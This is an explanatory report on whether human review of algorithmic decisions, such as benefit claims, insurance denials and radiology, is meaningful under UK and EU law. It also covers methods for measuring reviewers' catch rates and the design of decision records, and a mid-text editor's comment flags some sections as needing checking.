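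The United Kingdom's statutory test is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about which arrangements qualify.

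The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, is more specific. Reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and be able to go against it. A caseworker who only checks that the name on the screen matches the name on the file would fail this test, however long the check takes.

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions for oversight rather than testing who made a particular decision. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A system stays in this category even if a person makes the final decision. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit.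 Freshfields explains that the category depends on a system's purpose, which human oversight doesn't change.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since even trained physicians followed planted errors, and Green's objection to relying on human oversight also applies.

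Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an overseer needs competence, training, authority and the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. A benefits office must tell applicants that it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

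The list in Article 26 leaves out time and freedom from penalties for disagreeing, which overseers also need in practice. The Act doesn't say that "support" includes these, or that an overseer whose overrides are capped at 3% lacks authority, though a lawyer could argue both points. It also doesn't generally require anyone to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two people must usually verify a match before anybody acts on it.

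### The nH Predict lawsuit

A US lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict raises the question of whether two reviewers could exercise judgement when their employer allegedly set targets for agreeing with it. The algorithm estimates how long patients will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used it through its subsidiary naviHealth for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of public health insurance mainly for older people.

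The families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. According to their complaint, Gene Lokken fell at 91 and broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctor and therapists thought he needed more. His family then paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died. Dale Tetzloff had a stroke at 74, and his doctor recommended at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 40, and the family spent more than $70,000.

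A naviHealth case manager usually tracked the patient's progress against the estimate, and a physician then reviewed the case before the insurer denied further care. In principle, this was strong oversight, because both reviewers had clinical training and could consider facts about the patient that the estimate left out.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to a case manager's average across all patients, one person who needed another two weeks would use up the allowance for many others. The complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the estimates.

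UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. It described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and said that physicians decide when to deny care, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may have signed every denial, but the signature doesn't show how long they spent on the file or how often they refused to sign.

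The complaint also alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appeal usually win. But it says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That would be 2 appeals in 1,000 denials, too few to show how many of the other 998 were wrong. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so this is another example of selective labels. In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but other changes at the insurer could also explain it.

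In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The insurer had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and had not mentioned AI. The families could therefore argue that the insurer broke its promise, even without a general law against automated denials. The court did not decide in that ruling whether they were right. Later that year, it refused the insurer's request to have evidence gathered in stages.

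In February 2024, the US agency that runs Medicare told insurers that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending it. Insurers must consider the individual patient's condition. This rule is closer to the UK test than to SCHUFA, because it concerns the reasons for the decision more than how often the decision agrees with the algorithm.

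Europe's AI Act might not cover a private insurer that used a similar tool. The European Commission says that systems for pricing health insurance are high-risk, but that systems for checking whether a claim is valid are not. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

### What the organisation must explain

People subject to an automated decision have a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

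The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

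In the claims office, such an explanation might read: "We counted your redundancy payment as regular income. Without it, the system would have recommended granting your claim." The applicant could then send the redundancy letter.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's rights in each case.

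In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after the judge considered risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from checking the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found it sufficient that he could see his own answers and the resulting scores, and that outside studies had examined the tool. It also required that sentencing courts receive written warnings about the tool's limits.

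The court also held that a score may not be the determinative factor in a sentence. This test relies heavily on judges' accounts of their own reasoning, and a judge may believe that a score made no difference and still have been influenced by it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output. Affected people can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision need not be solely automated, so an applicant could use this right even if a caseworker had thoroughly reviewed the file. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and only to people who consider that the decision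 harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because it remains in the shadow of the GDPR.

### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed most of the oversight duties in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities among the reasons. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

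| AI Act duty | Position |
|---|---|
| Article 4: support staff in learning about AI | Applies now, but no longer requires a sufficient level of knowledge |
| Articles 14 and 26: oversight of systems for benefits, credit or hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26: oversight of AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
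| Compliance for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Due by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Article 86: explanation of decisions | Appears to apply now, but its practical effect is uncertain |

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect because the EU's amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the section that classifies systems as high-risk but not the chapter that contains the right to an explanation. An applicant could argue that the right has applied since 2 August 2026 because Annex III already lists benefits systems. The office could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

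The 2030 deadline matters most to a public claims office, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises accounting for it in procurement and contracts. An office that installs a system in 2026 could have more than three years before it must meet the AI Act's oversight requirements. The GDPR already applies, so an unlawful automated refusal can be challenged now.

### Who is liable

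Under SCHUFA, a company that calculates a score can have duties under Article 22 of the GDPR if others draw strongly on that score. In Europe, this weakens the defence suppliers often use, that their customers make the decisions. People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress, from the organisation responsible for the processing. If an outside company calculates the claims office's scores, an applicant may therefore have a claim against both the company and the office.

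*Mobley v. Workday* tests the same defence in a US court. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it doesn't make hiring decisions for its customers.

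In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If the software rejected some candidates and advanced others, as Mobley alleged, it was performing a task that employers traditionally do themselves. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated, but they suggest that a supplier can also be liable for a decision that an employer hands to it.

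A new EU directive on defective products also treats software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty medical system, but it wouldn't compensate an applicant merely for losing a benefit. Individual professionals risk being sued for negligence, and the mock-jury studies suggest that overruling a correct system may count against them in such cases.

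### The claims office under each test

The table below shows how the tests would probably apply to the imaginary office if it were in the EU or the UK. The last column gives the position once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

| Design | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: meaningful involvement | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a score and a caseworker decides | Applies if the caseworker draws strongly on the score | Depends on what the caseworker does | High-risk |
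| A clerk must send the recommended letter | Applies | No meaningful involvement | High-risk |
| A caseworker reviews the recommendation | Depends on how real the review is | Depends on how real the review is | High-risk |
| A caseworker decides and a system audits the decision | Probably doesn't apply, unless flags settle the result | Probably meaningful | May be exempt |

The EU and the UK differ most on the clerk's version. In the EU, the office would need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects applicants, since it has no contract with them and people who need the money can't easily consent freely. The UK generally allows such decisions if the office tells applicants about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

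But the UK still has stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Suppose two applicants miss the deadline, and one sends a letter showing that they were in hospital. If the system uses that letter, the office needs either explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest. The automated process may therefore be unlawful for the applicant who sent the letter, even if it is lawful for the other.

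The EU and UK tests could lead to different results for the scoring model even if the caseworker does the same work. Suppose a caseworker reads every file carefully and agrees with an accurate score 97% of the time. Under the UK test, the caseworker's involvement would probably count as meaningful. Under SCHUFA, an applicant could cite this agreement rate as evidence that the office draws strongly on the score. The office would then want evidence that the caseworker would have reached the same decisions without the score.

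The audit's position under the AI Act depends on how the office builds it. If the audit only applies rules that staff have written, such as the fourteen-day rule, it may not be an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) confirm that the Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system.

A more sophisticated audit might qualify for an exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes one for systems that detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns" and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. That wording fits a system that compares new decisions with old ones better than one that checks new decisions against a norm. Another exemption, for improving the result of a completed human activity, may fit the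 norm-checking system better. Neither applies if the system profiles applicants, for example by estimating how likely each is to commit fraud.

### Whether a checked decision is the person's own

SCHUFA doesn't settle cases where a person decides first and then changes the decision because of a system's flag. The office can argue that the caseworker formed an independent view, saw the flag and made the final choice. That argument is good if caseworkers often keep their original decisions, but much weaker if they change 95 of every 100 flagged decisions, because the flag then predicts the result about as well as a poor credit score did for the German lender.

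The direction of the change also matters. Suppose a caseworker grants a claim, the system flags it, and the caseworker then refuses it. The applicant has lost the money because of the flag, even though a person made both decisions. If the caseworker had refused the claim from the start, without a flag, it would be hard to say that the system had decided anything. The same software could therefore leave most decisions clearly human and make a few arguably automated.

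Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of data law. For now, the claims office would be safest treating every refusal that follows a flag as if Article 22 applied. It would need a legal basis for such refusals. It should also tell the applicant what the system flagged and have a different caseworker consider any objection.

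<!-- Note to the editor: the bundle had no pages on several matters the brief asks for, so these are told from general knowledge and need checking: Dun & Bradstreet Austria; the UK Act, its February 2026 start date and the regulator's guidance (newer guidance may exist); nH Predict (complaint, STAT reporting, rulings, Medicare guidance, Senate figures); Mobley v. Workday; the Uber and Pintarich cases; the 2018 EU guidance; the product liability directive; the proposed change to Article 22. The latest events I could give for nH Predict and Workday are from 2025, so their status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The reading of Article 86's start date follows the researcher's note, which found no commentary on it. -->

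## Measuring whether human review changes decisions

A caseworker's signature on a refusal shows who approved it, but not whether they read the file or whether the applicant would have received the same letter without review. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people change, is not much more informative, because a caseworker who never overrides the system might be careless, or the system might have made no mistakes that month.

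Even with more data, the rate at which reviewers reject a tool's recommendations is hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or the tool may have improved. They may also have checked less carefully, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. A high rejection rate isn't better evidence of careful review, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining individual cases alongside the numbers.

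### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each override 40.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 10 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 4% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 75% | 10% |
| Errors left | 80 | 132 |
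| Net change in errors | −20 | +32 |

The catch rate is the share of the 100 wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrected. The net change in errors is the number of wrong overrides minus the number of right ones. Reviewer B leaves more errors than the 100 that would have remained without review. Overriding 40 files at random would also correct four errors on average, so B's choices are no better than chance.

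Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An office also needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. If 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides only four files, all correctly, 96 errors remain.

At three minutes a case, A and B each spend 50 hours on review. A removes 20 errors, or one every two and a half hours, while B makes decisions worse. Two and a half hours is little time to prevent an error that would have left a family without its home, but a lot to prevent a one-day delay in a small payment.

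An expert can work out the net change by re-deciding only the 40 overrides, because agreements don't change the recommendation. To find the catch rate, the expert also has to estimate how many errors remain among the 960 agreements, which is 70 for A.

### What a study of 32,501 scans leaves unknown

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans. The figures come from a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that specialists reviewed every scan on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of these cases.

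Respiratory Therapy adds that radiologists found 483 clots that the AI had missed. With the published percentages, this is enough to reconstruct approximate counts.

| | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reported a clot, radiologist did not | about 185 | about 158 | about 27 |
| Radiologist reported a clot, AI did not | about 540 | 483 | about 55 |
| Both agreed | about 31,780 | Unknown | Unknown |

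The radiologists' reports therefore contained about 560 fewer errors than the AI's output, a large benefit. But the share of the AI's errors that they caught is unknown, because the study reviewed only disagreements and so could not detect clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

The same gap affects the study's most impressive figure, that radiologists working with the AI found 99.2% of clots. The counts above produce 99.2% only if none of the roughly 29,000 scans that both the radiologist and the AI called clear contained a clot. If one in 200 of them did, the radiologists missed about 145 more clots, and the true figure is about 95%.

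"Overrode" is also too strong a word. The radiologists had access to the AI's output, and the study measured whether their reports matched it, so we don't know what they would have written without it. Seeing the output also affects how often the radiologists are right when they disagree with the AI. When they accept its correct findings, those cases no longer count as disagreements, and the remaining ones tend to favour the radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI algorithm's output on the old scans of 3,316 patients with the original reports. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. Counting false alarms too, the AI was right in 69 of 94 disagreements, although the hospitals and patients also differed between the two studies.

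Even the Northwell verdicts seem less settled than a single percentage makes them look. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, an earlier report on the same scans, said the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published share. Using that figure, the benefit falls from about 560 errors to 390.

Northwell researchers later used a more informative design to study brain aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. Russo explains in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that they ran an AI tool on 3,856 scans in "shadow mode", hiding its output from the radiologists. The radiologists found 71.8% of the known aneurysms and the AI found 84.6%. These figures fit a total of 195 aneurysms, of which both found 110, only the AI found 55 and only the radiologists found 30.

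This total also omits any aneurysm that both missed, but we can roughly estimate how many there were because the radiologists and the AI made separate readings. The radiologists found 110 of the 165 aneurysms that the AI found, or two thirds. If they found two thirds of all aneurysms, the 140 they found imply a total of 210, so both missed about 15. The number both missed is probably higher, because an aneurysm that is hard for one to see is likely to be hard for the other. The lung study doesn't allow this estimate, because its radiologists' readings weren't independent of the AI.

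### Planting errors

An office can directly measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors. Airports do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The claims office could put some wrong recommendations in the queue, count how many the caseworkers correct, and stop the ones they miss before any letter goes out.

The result is less precise than it looks. If a caseworker catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is

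1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. With 25 planted errors, the margin doubles to 18 points. To halve it instead, the office would need 400. A small test can reveal that hardly anyone is checking, but it can't rank caseworkers fairly.

The choice of errors matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors, but the claims office should still plant some refusals where a request for documents is missing, as well as some with the wrong income. Litvak didn't measure false positives. If the office doesn't either, a caseworker who rejects every recommendation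 would get full marks.

Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, which can make people better at finding them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planted errors should therefore be rare, though the test then takes longer.

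A low catch rate can have several causes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. The office should therefore record whether caseworkers noticed each planted error as well as whether they corrected it. A caseworker who noticed an error but couldn't stop the letter needs more authority rather than training.

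### Recording first judgments and randomizing advice

If caseworkers judge each case before seeing the recommendation, as Darapaneni and colleagues also advise, the office can use their first answers to measure the recommendation's effect. Suppose a caseworker's first answer differs from the recommendation in 150 of 1,000 files, and an expert finds that the system was right in 90 and the caseworker in 60.

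| | Caseworker switches to the recommendation | Caseworker keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| System was right (90 files) | 70 | 20 |
| Caseworker was right (60 files) | 35 | 25 |

The advice removed 70 of the errors the caseworker made alone and added 35, a net reduction of 35. The caseworker corrected 25 of the system's errors and added 20, a net reduction of only 5. The final decisions would show 45 overrides, slightly more than half of them right, but not that the caseworker gave up 35 of 60 correct objections.

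This method depends on people taking the first answer seriously, and some will enter anything if they know the recommendation is one click away. Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. The office could limit both problems, and the extra work, by asking for a first answer on only a random tenth of files.

Another option is to randomly show the recommendation for some files and hide it for others, as in the Wisconsin bail trial. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar experiment at NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help.

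Randomizing advice is the most convincing test of its effect on people, but it requires many files. If advice reduces errors from 10% to 8%, the office would need about 3,200 files with advice and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An expert would have to re-decide all 6,400. Caseworkers who see the advice on half of their files may also learn its patterns and apply them to the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

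### Auditing agreements

None of these methods removes the need to check decisions on which the system and the caseworker agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Suppose an expert re-decides a random 100 of reviewer A's 960 agreements and finds 7 errors. That suggests about 67 missed errors across all 960, so A's estimated catch rate is 30 out of 97, or 31%. Because the sample is small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 132, which puts the catch rate between 19% and 48%.

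Detecting rare errors requires larger samples. Even if an expert checks 300 cases where the human and the AI agreed and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could be as high as 1%. Among the 29,000 lung scans that both the radiologist and the AI called clear, a 1% error rate would mean 290 missed clots.

The expert shouldn't know what the system recommended or what the caseworker decided, since either could influence the expert's answer. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. Two radiologists independently reviewed the scans that an AI tool had marked positive and a random selection of those it had marked negative, without knowing which were which. A third radiologist settled their disagreements. They reviewed 200 scans from a group of 5,042 patients, so the method doesn't require experts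 to review every case.

An office that hasn't yet tested its human review should at least state what share of errors it assumes reviewers catch. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents before a business deploys them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or explicitly assume. Writing down an assumption such as "caseworkers catch 80% of errors" may lead a manager to question the basis for it.

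### When the right answer comes late or never

Inspectors may take months to discover that a claimant was ineligible, and some files never get an outcome because of selective labels. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past outcomes can't establish the current error rate without an assumption about how quickly that rate can change. This is because the automated decisions still awaiting outcomes could all be right or all be wrong, and everything the office has seen so far would look the same.

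Deng proposes auditing a random share of automated decisions, using only the answers that have arrived, and adding an allowance for their age. Suppose these audits show, with high confidence, that at most 3% of automatic grants were wrong. The answers are four months old on average, and the office assumes that the error rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a month, so it should plan for an error rate of up to 5%. If the office's limit is 4%, caseworkers should keep reviewing those claims.

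The half-point allowance is the weak part, because no one can confirm it from recent data. If the error rate can rise by a full point a month, the office should plan for 7%. Someone has to choose the allowance in advance and defend it, much as someone has to defend the weights in a prescriptive system.

While it waits for answers, the office can watch for changes in the kinds of applicants, the time caseworkers take and the override rate. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring when outcomes come late or never. These measures can show that something has changed, but not whether decisions have become worse. If the override rate falls from 30% to 12%, the office should audit cases where caseworkers agreed with the recommendation, whatever the manager suspects caused the drop.

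Discretionary decisions may never have a right answer, but the office can ask several experts to re-decide them independently, using only what the caseworker knew at the time. Suppose the experts clearly support 25 of 40 overrides, clearly reject 8 and split on the other 7. Counting the split cases first against the caseworker and then in their favour gives a net benefit of 10 to 24 decisions. Reporting this range is more honest than forcing the experts to vote on each case. The whole range is positive here, so the office knows that review helps.

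Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for such a panel. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that it will count against them. A month without appeals may be due to an unclear or discouraging refusal letter rather than to correct refusals.

### Spending limited review time

Review can correct decisions or measure how good they are, and the best files to review for one purpose aren't always the best for the other. For correction, the office should compare how much harm an hour of review prevents in different files. Reviewer A removes 20 errors in 50 hours, or 0.4 an hour. Suppose files that mention an eviction take 15 minutes each and review removes 10 errors per 100 files, which is also 0.4 an hour. If an error in an eviction case does five times as much harm as other errors,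 those files should come first.

For measurement, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from an old rule in survey statistics. The number of human checks on each type of case should be proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per check).

Difficulty here means how much the human answers still vary after the AI's predictions have explained what they can.

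| Type of claim | Importance | Difficulty | Cost per check | Share of 140 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 20 |
| Late | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 40 |
| Facing eviction | 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 80 |

Late claims are four times as difficult as routine ones but get only twice as many checks, because the number of checks rises with the square root of difficulty. If an eviction check cost four times as much as the others, eviction claims would get the same number of checks as late ones.

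Nobody knows the difficulties at the start, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them from the checks as they come in. In simulations, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The gains were larger in constructed scenarios where importance, difficulty and cost all varied widely. A small office could reasonably start with an equal split and then move checks toward the types of claim that produce surprises.

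Measurement and correction also take time from the same caseworkers. Deng found that an office that does too few audits has to wait longer before it can safely automate anything, while too many audits eventually add more work than automation saves. The office should reserve time for random checks before it schedules urgent files, which will otherwise fill the whole week.

### What a decision record should contain

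The tests above measure how well a reviewer performs overall. But an applicant who asks about one refusal needs a record of that decision, and so does an office that is legally required to explain it.

| What to record | What it lets someone find out later |
|---|---|
| The information available, and when the caseworker could open it | Whether they could have known about the hospital stay |
| The recommendation, and the version of the system that produced it | Whether the mistake began with the system |
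| The caseworker's first view, if the office asked for one | Whether the recommendation changed their mind |
| The final choice, and when they made it | What took effect, and how long they had the file |
| The reasons, for agreements as well as overrides | Which facts and which rule they relied on |
| Who had authority to decide, and who objected | Whom to question, and whether anyone gave a warning |

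In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives ten questions for such a record from what a reader needs to do with it: explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes includes most of the items above and also asks what the decision does *not* establish. For example, a refusal for missing proof of rent doesn't establish that the applicant earns too much. Without a note of this, a caseworker who sees "refused" when handling next year's application may assume that the applicant's income was too high.

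The timing of the record matters as much as its content. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions at companies developing advanced AI, proposes completing the record before anyone acts on the decision. A supervisor would see objectors' names but the public would not, so that junior staff could object without being penalized. The same arrangement would suit the claims office, where a caseworker may be reluctant to put a complaint about the override cap in a file that the applicant can read.

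One missing field can make a question unanswerable, however detailed the rest of the record is. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can check. For example, if the claims office doesn't record when the recommendation appeared on screen, nobody can establish whether the caseworker's "first view" came before it.

Records of individual decisions also leave out the conditions in which people made them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for keeping records throughout the process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. For example, if a file shows that a caseworker approved a wrongful refusal, but no record shows that the manager had capped overrides at 3%, the caseworker seems to be at fault. However,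 recording everything threatens privacy and can make the useful records hard to find.

### How records fail

Boilerplate is probably the most common failure. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 online platforms explaining why they had restricted a user's content or account, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 did not. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, but the result seems plausible.

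Software can't reliably detect empty or formulaic records. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected all 51 versions with a required part missing but none of the other 113, and it accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks can find blanks, but they can't distinguish a specific reason from a formulaic one. A manager could test for formulaic reasons by shuffling ten written reasons and asking a colleague to match them to their files. If the colleague can't, the reasons aren't specific to the files.

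Missing agreements are harder to notice because the record format may leave them out. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format that records the system's output, the person's choice, their role and how long they took. But when a model makes the decision, the format requires a name and a reason only if somebody overrides it. Reviewer A's records would include reasons for the 40 overrides but not for the 960 recommendations A accepted, including the 70 wrong ones. The format does require a name and a reason for decisions classified as human, so the office could collect both for every reviewed case by classifying it that way. However, writing 1,000 reasons would take a lot of time and encourage more boilerplate. Requiring full reasons for every override and a random tenth of agreements seems a better use of caseworkers' time,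 provided that they don't learn which agreements are in the sample until they have decided.

A record can also be specific and complete but false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Checking the record alone can't detect this, so the office needs evidence that the caseworker doesn't control. If the record says that the caseworker read the applicant's letter at 10:15, the document system's log should show that somebody opened it.
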